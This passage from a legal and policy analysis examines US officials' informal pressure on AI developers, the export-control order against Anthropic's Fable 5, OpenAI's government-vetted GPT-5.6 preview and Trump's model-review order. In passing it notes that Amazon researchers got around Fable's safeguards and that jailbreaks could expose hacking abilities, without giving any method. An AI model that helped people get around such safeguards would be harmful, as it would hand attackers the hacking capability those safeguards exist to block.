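No single factor decides a case. A threat need not be explicit, and an offer to overlook other violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Vullo could not defend herself by pointing out that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal. But officials remain free to argue forcefully for what they want. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the boundary between convincing and coercing as a fine line.

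Scholars and judges have disagreed about how much pressure turns a request into a demand. Before *Vullo*, some appeals courts looked for threats serious enough to overwhelm the company. Lakier argues that *Vullo* rejects this approach and forbids any deliberate use of threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. She concedes that lower courts may not read it that way, because the justices did not expressly overrule the earlier decisions. A judge might doubt that a phone call could overwhelm an AI developer with billions of dollars and a large legal department, but on Lakier's reading that doubt would not give the government a defence.

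### Who can sue

People who sue over official pressure must also link it to their own injury. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) likens that campaign to the Rhode Island commission's, because officials in both cases approached intermediaries instead of the speakers. But the Supreme Court ruled against the claimants by six votes to three, without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone, because the claimants had not shown that particular officials caused particular platforms to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen to them again. The platforms had their own rules and had been removing similar posts before the pressure began.

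A developer that delayed a model under pressure could show a direct loss much more easily. But it also has the most to lose by suing, since it will soon want to release another model and will face the same officials. Its customers have less to fear from officials, but their case is weaker. They would have to prove that the government, and not the developer's own caution, kept the model from them. If the model had since been released, they would also have trouble showing that a court order could still help them.

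### From books to AI models

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* are about speech and do not give companies a general right to be free from official pressure. In a separate opinion in *Vullo*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce ordinary laws. Kennedy pressured the steel companies over prices, so these cases would not have helped them.

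To rely on these cases, a developer would first have to connect the release of a model with protected expression. It might argue that the model's answers are speech, or that its own decisions about how the model should answer are. It would then have to show that officials wanted to punish or suppress that expression. This is probably harder, because officials who delay a model that can break into computer systems are worried about what people could do with it, whatever opinions it expresses.

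Under the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in Vullo's case, a developer would not need to prove that a model is speech if officials had delayed its release to punish the company for its public statements. Vullo argued that she had only dealt with insurers' business relationships, which are not speech. The Court replied that this made no difference if her aim was to suppress the NRA's advocacy. Justice Jackson thought such claims fit better under retaliation law, where much depends on whether the government would have acted anyway.

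If the officials' only motive is security, the First Amendment is unlikely to help the developer. The factors in *Vullo* are still a sensible way to judge whether a company had a real choice, even if the answer has no legal consequence. The complaint in *Bantam Books* about missing safeguards also applies to AI models, because if a developer complies after a phone call, the government never has to prove its case.

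### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic shut off its models on 12 June, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science policy, then asked OpenAI to give the model only to a few partners that the government had approved. The administration was still working out how to test new models. Axios reported that the US government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

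OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below the "critical" level for hacking in its internal safety framework.

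On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that the release would be limited. The Information, which broke the story, quoted a memo he sent the next day saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman also spoke to Lutnick that Wednesday, and according to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying The Information's report, describes what is probably the same conversation. It reports that OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, and that Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

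The preview began on Friday 26 June with roughly 20 partners, each approved by the government (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Telegraph India noted that OpenAI did not name them. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* reports that the company had expected a staggered release but not a hard cap on numbers, though none of the larger outlets reports this.

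OpenAI's public statement played down the government's role in choosing the partners, saying only that their participation "has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, add that OpenAI described sharing names with the government and receiving feedback. Feedback could mean anything from a comment to a veto. Altman's memo to staff suggests a veto, and he had less reason to be diplomatic there than in a public announcement.

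OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the statement that announced it. The company wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement because it saw a limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also wanted to help the administration design a repeatable process for later models.

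CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026). The public release followed on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied this green light: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decided timing and scope, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. But *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, so the company seems to have waited for permission.

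#### Could OpenAI have refused?

The two White House offices that made the request cannot block a model themselves, but Lutnick's department can restrict access to one through export controls, and did so 12 days before he spoke to Altman. The justices in *Vullo* observed that a local group would react differently to a strongly worded letter from a federal prosecutor than to one from a school board in another state. CAISI has no power to block anything, so a request from it alone would have been much easier to turn down.

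No published account describes an official threatening OpenAI with a penalty. Officials hardly needed to, because Fable 5 was still offline on 24 June and every developer knew why. If Lutnick did warn OpenAI against proceeding, as The Information reported, the most obvious consequence of going ahead was a letter like the one he had sent Anthropic.

OpenAI's reaction is harder to interpret. The company described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and it was already cooperating before the shutdown gave it a reason to be afraid. It also had its own reason for caution, writing in its announcement that it was releasing GPT-5.6 in phases partly because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But it also called the restriction the best path to a full release, so it evidently expected refusal to delay that release longer.

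OpenAI probably could not have refused safely, so the request was an informal demand, though a fairly mild one. The request would make a poor First Amendment case. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that officials disliked anything OpenAI or its model had said. A customer left out of the preview could cite "at their request" as evidence that the government was responsible, but the government could point to OpenAI's own reasons for a phased release. The preview also ended before a court was likely to rule.

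### The calls of 12 June

Anthropic could not safely refuse on 12 June. The officials on the calls included Lutnick, who could impose export controls within hours and did. If officials had already announced the controls, as Anthropic's side maintains, the calls were at most a threat and perhaps only notice of a decision already made. If officials turned to the controls only after Amodei declined to withdraw Fable 5, the calls began as a request, but refusing it carried a severe penalty.

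Lutnick's letter turned the pressure into an order. This partly answers the complaint in *Bantam Books*, because an order gives a company something definite to challenge in court. But officials had already asked by phone for Fable 5 to be withdrawn from everyone, while the letter covered only foreign destinations and foreign persons. Anthropic ended up withdrawing it from everyone, although Commerce probably could not have ordered that directly, because export rules do not normally govern domestic sales to Americans.

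### India's advisory of March 2024

Two years earlier, India's government had tried to control the release of AI models without a new law. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory about AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering such models to Indian users, and to label them as possibly unreliable. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

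The ministry called the document an advisory, but used it to warn of penal consequences for breaking the Information Technology Act and its rules. The ministry administers that act, which protects platforms from liability for their users' posts only if they meet certain conditions. A large platform would have taken a serious risk by ignoring the advisory, even though the act does not require AI models to be licensed. Smaller companies could not tell whether the advisory applied to them until a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, explained on social media that the permission requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups.

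The episode is also more closely tied to speech than either American case. About a week before the advisory, Chandrasekhar had accused Google of breaking Indian law over its chatbot Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. An American court considering the same sequence of events would at least have to ask whether the ministry was trying to control what chatbots said about politicians.

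Indian founders and foreign investors immediately criticised the advisory. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission. Because the ministry had made its demand in writing to many companies at once, critics could quote the text and ask what it meant, which nobody outside Anthropic and the government could do with the calls of 12 June.

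### The case for informal contact

Informal contact can be much quicker than the alternatives. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, the administration had not finished its framework for reviewing models. Officials could have let the launch go ahead, or sent another export letter and risked a second worldwide shutdown. Instead they asked for a limited preview, and the public waited 13 days. Officials could also adjust the arrangement as they learned more. OpenAI planned to add partners after the first week, and its engineers could respond to problems as CAISI found them. Keeping the conversation private also keeps attackers from learning where a model's safeguards are weak.

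Companies sometimes welcome this kind of contact, and Amazon used it to report its concerns about Fable 5. On the day GPT-5.6 came out, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Smillie. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cairncross also took part. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks and expected the next release to go more smoothly. He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the testing led to real improvements, the delay may have been worth it. Lakier, who wants strict limits on jawboning, accepts that much informal pressure is lawful and that some of it makes powerful companies more responsive to the public.

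But Altman's praise is weak evidence that OpenAI had a free choice. He spoke on the day his company finally got its release, and it would need the same officials' goodwill for the next one. Silverstein was cooperative too. Altman also attached the condition that the process be "understandable, fair and quick", and outsiders can check only whether it was quick. He did not say what OpenAI had changed, and neither the company nor the government explained how they chose the 20 partners.

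Some critics see these interventions as a licensing system. Roytburg and Nolan quote one of them, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complaining that the system has no consistent rules. Informal contact works well while officials write a procedure, but it is harder to defend as a permanent substitute because each company has to guess the consequences of refusing.

If CNBC's report of 17 July is right that officials were choosing who got early access to new models, the practice did not end with GPT-5.6. It is hard to tell how common it has become since then. Lakier points out that officials can hide informal pressure from the public much more easily than formal action. The request to OpenAI became public because people who knew about Altman's staff meeting talked to reporters and OpenAI then chose to mention it. A developer that postpones a launch after a phone call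 from an official can give the public a different reason for the delay.

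## Whether access to a model is an export

For the order in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic to be lawful, export law had to control Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a customer's use of them had to count as an export, and the provisions Lutnick cited had to apply to foreigners everywhere. Anthropic was not shipping anything, because its customers used the models over the internet. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

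### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. According to BIS's *Part 734*, they apply to almost every item in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world.

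But an exporter needs a licence only if some other part of the regulations requires one. That depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, each with a classification number, and sets licence requirements by destination. It also restricts some uses and users regardless of the item. A company might need no licence to send a machine to a carmaker in France but need one to send it to a missile factory in Russia.

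BIS usually changes these requirements by publishing a rule. An "is informed" letter is quicker because BIS only has to write to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A public restriction often follows.

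Officials can also skip the usual consultation. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. S&P Global reported that the order to Anthropic had no interagency review, and Kessler said none was required.

This makes sense when BIS learns that a sensitive shipment is about to leave. A letter about one kind of chip and one buyer also leaves the company little doubt about what it must stop. Lutnick used the same kind of letter to cover every foreigner in the world, and Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented.

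According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation about foreign military intelligence, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the emerging-technology section of the 2018 act. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

### Whether a model is a controlled item

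This is the government's easiest task, because the military-intelligence regulation applies to any item within the scope of the export rules. Commerce only had to show that a model is software or technology, not that it appears on the control list. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself.

Mayer Brown is more doubtful about treating a whole model, rather than just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had never done so, and Lutnick did not identify any product whose development, production or use required these models. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a chatbot.

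The Biden administration had dealt with model weights more directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, mainly covered advanced chips but also put model weights on the export control list under the number 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

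Commerce had not formally repealed the rule, though many accounts of the Anthropic order, including those of Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review, treat it as gone. Commerce told the GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking was complete. According to Pillsbury, the GAO decided that the planned repeal was not yet final, but that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress vote to overturn agency rules. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found the position unchanged as of mid-2026. The official text of 17 August 2026 still contained a section on foreign-made model weights.

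In June 2026, Commerce had a control on model weights in its rules that it had promised not to enforce. Reviving it would have embarrassed the administration, which had said the rule stifled innovation. It would also have done little about the bypass that worried officials, because customers never receive the weights.

Anthropic might argue that Fable 5 falls under an exclusion for published material. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, the export rules do not apply to software or technology that a company has made available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Posting it on the internet or selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one can be enough. Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the rules. The argument looks weak for the weights, which Anthropic keeps secret, and for Mythos 5, which it never offered to the public.

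The exclusion is a bigger problem for the government's claim about access. Anthropic has exported Fable's underlying technology only if customers receive it along with the model's answers. But in that case, Anthropic had been giving the technology to anyone who signed up, and could argue that it was published. The government's best answer would probably rely on Anthropic's terms of use, because the exclusion does not apply if those terms restrict what customers can pass on.

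### Whether using a model releases technology

The export rules have different tests for users abroad and users in the United States. Sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export. For a foreign person inside the country, 15 C.F.R. 734.13 counts only the release of technology or source code (the instructions that programmers write and can read), which it calls a "deemed export". The section excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. A foreign engineer in Texas can therefore receive a program's object code without a deemed export, but might need a licence to see its source code.

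A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that merely seeing equipment does not necessarily teach someone how to make it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because nobody has yet learned anything. Harvard Law Review applies this reasoning to Fable 5, whose customers send prompts and receive answers but never see the model's weights, design or source code.

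BIS has also said repeatedly that selling the use of a computer is different from exporting what is on it:

- In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the export rules, because the provider was not sending the customer any item. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
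- In 2011 it decided that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud company's servers does not thereby receive a deemed export of the customers' files, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The technician's access to other controlled technology could still require a licence.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with customers who use programs online without downloading them. BIS concluded that no software is exported when a foreign user runs a program on an American server.

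The 2014 opinion is the closest to Fable's case. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on all three opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. An AI company that followed the 2009 opinion would have had no export-control reason to collect its customers' nationalities, which Anthropic needed to know on 12 June to keep serving Americans.

The opinions are only a partial defence. BIS based each on the facts it had been given, and in 2009 it warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The customers in that case ran their own data through the provider's machines, whereas Fable generates new material for its users. BIS also said in 2009 that instructions or consulting on how to use the service could count as technology if they were not publicly available. A detailed answer about how to break into a computer system is arguably more like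 consulting than like rented computing power. In 2014, just before concluding that there was no export of software, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", but it did not explain when.

The rules give little support to the idea that every use of a model releases the model, but they leave more room to argue that a particular answer is an export.

### Whether the order could cover every foreigner

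The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as a group of heavily restricted countries that includes Iran and North Korea. It defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, and gives Russia's GRU as an example.

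The regulation defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly too, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation. Using Fable to steal emails might not qualify. But BIS can also act on an unacceptable risk that an item will reach one of these organisations, so the government would not have to connect a model with a weapon. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to a finding of risk.

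That risk makes a much weaker case for a ban on all foreigners. The government could argue that anyone abroad might pass access on, and that Anthropic could not reliably tell who was using an account. Officials' suspicions about SK Telecom, which the company rejected, show the kind of indirect route that worried them. But the regulation lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports", and it is a stretch to describe every use by every foreigner as specific when the risk of diversion is so different for a Canadian accountant and a GRU officer.

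The licensing procedure is an equally poor fit. Anyone who applies under this regulation must describe the known military-intelligence use or user, and BIS presumes it will refuse. That is sensible for an application to supply the GRU, but if Anthropic had applied for a license to serve the Canadian accountant, it would have had no such use to describe and would still have faced the presumption.

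The emerging-technology provision suits the government better because it has no list of countries and expressly allows Commerce to impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a licence. But section 4817, as FindLaw reproduces it, limits those controls to technology that the government has identified through a regular interagency process, which must include a period for public notice and comment. Officials must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would stop it from spreading. Anthropic raised similar questions when it argued that other companies' models could do the same things as Fable.

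Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed this process. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, they also asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk and whether other developers would receive similar letters. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that officials put these two models through the process. Commerce might still point to an earlier identification of a broader class of technology, if there was one.

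Section 4817 also forbids Commerce to use this power on anything described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), a part of the main emergency sanctions law that exempts "informational materials" from controls. Congress wrote this limit into the provision that Lutnick cited, although Harvard Law Review describes it as one that the export rules lack, which may be true of the rules in general. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, Commerce could not restrict them under section 4817.

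Lutnick cited two provisions. The first can be invoked quickly by letter but concerns a short list of countries. The second can apply worldwide but requires public consultation first. Citing both does not obviously solve either problem.

### Weights, dangerous answers or any use

Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible aims of an order to stop exporting a model: keeping foreigners from getting the weights, from getting particular dangerous answers, or from using the model at all. Lutnick's order covered all use.

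Suppose three French citizens send Fable 5 the same prompt, asking it to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. One is an engineer in Paris, another is a student in Boston, and the third works for Anthropic in San Francisco. The two in America are not permanent residents.

| What the government controls | Engineer in Paris | Student in Boston | Anthropic employee |
|---|---|---|---|
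| The weights | No export | No export | A deemed export only if the employee's work gives access to the weights |
| Dangerous answers | An export if the answer contains controlled software or technology | A deemed export if the answer contains controlled technology or source code | The same as for the student |
| Any use of the model | An export, on Commerce's reading | A deemed export to France, on Commerce's reading | The same as for the student |

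A control on weights fits the law best but would not affect this prompt. The engineer and the student never receive the weights, and the employee does not receive them by typing a question. If the employee's job involves handling the weights directly, that access is probably a release. But Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix its safeguards, and would make it harder for American AI companies to hire from abroad.

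If the control covers dangerous answers, whether there is an export depends on what Fable writes. If its safeguards send the question to Opus 4.8, Fable has produced nothing to export. If Fable only repeats a flaw that is already in a public database, the published-information exclusion should apply, which is relevant because Anthropic says the flaws in Amazon's report were already known. Newly written attack code is a better candidate for control. Fable would normally write it as source code. Sending that code to the engineer could be an export, and releasing it to the other two could be a deemed export. If the student received only object code, the deemed export rule would not apply, although sending the same file to Paris could still be an export.

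Even then, the government would have to explain why sending this code to someone from France requires a licence. It could identify a controlled item that the code helps someone develop or use, and show that the licence requirement for that item covers France. Or it could show a risk that the code would reach one of the military-intelligence organisations.

A control on any use is the broadest of the possible controls and has the weakest basis in the rules. It applies to all three people whatever they ask, so the student would need a licence even to have Fable translate a recipe. France is not on the list in the military-intelligence regulation, and none of the three works for a foreign army, so Commerce would have to base the control on the chance that one of them would pass something on.

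### The government's strongest replies

#### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably argue that access is equivalent to release because enough answers can transfer much of what makes the model valuable.

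Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of copying is only potential access, which BIS said in 2016 was not a release. It also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code.

The comparison helps the student in Boston more than the engineer in Paris, because the object code exclusion applies only to deemed exports. The government could also point out that BIS had to write an exclusion for object code and has never written one for access to AI models.

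Distillation is a better argument for restricting some users than for restricting all of them. An account that sends millions of carefully chosen questions might well be extracting the model's abilities, but someone who asks for help with an essay is not. Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to detect and block large-scale copying or to cut off particular laboratories, and the risk of distillation would have supported such an order much better.

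#### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein offers the government a more promising theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that tells a foreign user how to build or use them is then arguably technology itself, even if it reveals nothing about how Fable works. This theory avoids the problem of whether anything was released, since the user receives the answer.

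Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not write his order this way. He imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name and did not identify the controlled items their answers might help someone build. Future answers also do not exist yet, so banning access to them looks like banning potential access.

Rozenshtein writes that the government would have to defend a ban on all use as a precaution. If Anthropic could not reliably stop Fable from giving dangerous answers, barring foreigners from using it was the only sure way to keep those answers from them. The legal question would then depend on how good the safeguards were, which the published evidence does not settle. The theory is easier to apply to Mythos 5, which had no filter for hacking.

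#### Acting before it is too late

Some specialists think the government was right to act first. Loveless (2026), writing as an export attorney in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is persuaded that if a jailbreak could give foreigners access to hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This view assumes that there was a deemed export to stop, which is the point in dispute.

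Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. A government can restrict a model only when the model adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive ability. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the case for the second, broader approach, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof that a model offers something new may act too late. Hoefer also doubts that the agencies have the expertise to keep judging what is new, and expects them to drift towards the broader approach, which would cover almost every frontier model, because it is easier to administer.

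This is a reasonable argument for giving the government power to act quickly, but it is weaker evidence that Congress had already done so. The emerging-technology provision requires officials to consider foreign progress and the likely effect of a control, so Congress apparently wanted them to ask whether a restriction would be effective.

### Other powers the government might have used

Commerce could have published a control that applied to every developer, so that other developers could see where the threshold was. BIS has a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for items it wants to restrict while it decides how to classify them permanently. Mayer Brown suggests using it once officials have worked out which technical features of a model concern them. But listing a model would not settle whether using it is an export.

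The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also regulate services, because its rules restrict certain activities by Americans that support foreign military intelligence. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* states that such restrictions can apply even when the item involved is outside the export rules. Commerce might therefore have been able to forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU without proving that an answer releases technology. Such an order would have been much narrower, and of limited use against a user who used a false name.

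The Treasury Department's sanctions office can restrict services more easily, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But Harvard Law Review considers sanctions an even weaker legal basis for the June order, partly because of the protection for informational materials and partly because the office has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. In addition, the emergency order on information technology that might have supported such a restriction was aimed at imports.

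### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power that Lutnick claimed by letting it regulate remote access to items under the export rules. The bill was still pending in Congress on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown, which sees the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this authority.

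The bill is evidence of how people understood the law before June, but it does not prove they were right. Lawmakers sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and only one chamber had passed this one. Even if it became law, Commerce would need a lawful basis for requiring a licence and for applying the requirement worldwide. Rozenshtein describes the bill as covering foreign remote access, so it might not apply to the French student in Boston.

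### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order on 23 June, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company says that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the export and emergency-powers statutes allow. It also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials. Its complaint disputes the weakest of the government's premises, that access over the internet is a release of technology.

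Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the withdrawal was formal, so there was no longer a licence requirement for a judge to strike down. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue another letter at any time, and Kessler's remark in July about the tools at BIS's disposal would support that argument. Legion would still have to persuade a judge that the threat to its own business was real enough, and the export statute sharply limits court review. No ruling on the merits appears to have been reported.

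BIS had not settled the matter by rule either as of 17 August 2026. Its regulations still defined export and release as they had before the order, and neither definition mentioned access to an AI model. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. But when a Republican member asked about the agency's policies, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

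## What the voluntary review consists of

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement on 2 June 2026.

The new review works quite differently from Biden's requirement, though PPC Land describes the two as structurally close. Biden's order required developers to report the results of tests they ran themselves. Under Trump's order, developers can choose to hand over the model itself so that officials can run their own tests.

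### The drafts of May 2026

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's cyber office was also working on a rule requiring the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments use them. The signed order includes the plan for early access but not the testing rule, and it makes no test compulsory, even for models the government uses.

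Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives to attend. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump said publicly that he did not want the government to slow innovation. This is consistent with the report about Sacks, but it isn't clear from Trump's explanation which part of the draft either man disliked.

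Government lawyers were still discussing the order three days later. One of the records that officials have since had to list in a lawsuit is a seven-page draft dated 24 May, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The draft includes a discussion of legal authority between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law.

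Trump signed the order on 2 June without a public ceremony. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Both can be right, because the most important change was to one number, the maximum days of access the government gets to a model before other organisations receive it. Officials had planned for 90 days, and the signed order allows 30. According to BGR, companies had pushed for 14. BGR also notes that the final version gave a role to the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and export controls.

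The shorter period lets a developer release a finished model up to two months sooner, but it also gives officials that much less time to test the model and use it to find flaws in their own systems. For comparison, Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview nine weeks before it released Fable 5 to the public.

### What the delay changed

The 12-day postponement probably made little difference to the events of June. Trump gave the agencies 60 days to design the review, so if he had signed on 21 May, the design would have been due on 20 July, after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. For the review to be ready for Fable 5 on the same schedule, Trump would have had to sign by 10 April, three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

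The administration's slow start in April mattered more. An order signed by 27 April could have produced a procedure in time for GPT-5.6, but officials were only beginning to brief companies then. They therefore dealt with both Fable and GPT-5.6 during the 60 days, when companies knew a review was coming but had no way to go through it. In late July, when the framework was nearly complete, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of uncertainty about what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary.

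An earlier review might not have prevented Fable's shutdown. The government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Amazon's researchers found a way around them afterwards. The order has no procedure for problems discovered after a model is released.

### How the review works

The text that the White House issued puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, in charge of designing the review. They must consult several White House officials and the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The process has five steps:

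1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests, or benchmark, that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
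4. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The most natural reading is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a particular model has passed it, but the second role is less clear. The director makes "such a determination", but those words follow a sentence about setting the threshold, and a developer with a question about one model is supposed to approach "the Federal Government".

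A developer can opt out of steps three to five but not the benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA may assess a model without telling the developer the result, because agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute as warning that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". In practice, this probably applies mostly to models already on sale, which the NSA can use as any customer would. The agency would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

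#### When the 30 days begin

In the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before its public release. Many summaries, including PPC Land's, instead describe the 30 days as running up to the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 10 September and to the public on 1 October, it could give the government access from 11 August, more than seven weeks before the public release. The order sets no limit on the length of the partner stage, which lasted 13 days for GPT-5.6.

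The order sets no minimum period of access either. A developer that gave officials a model for two days before sending it to partners would still meet the order's terms, though that might be too short for the testers to learn much.

#### A head start for defenders

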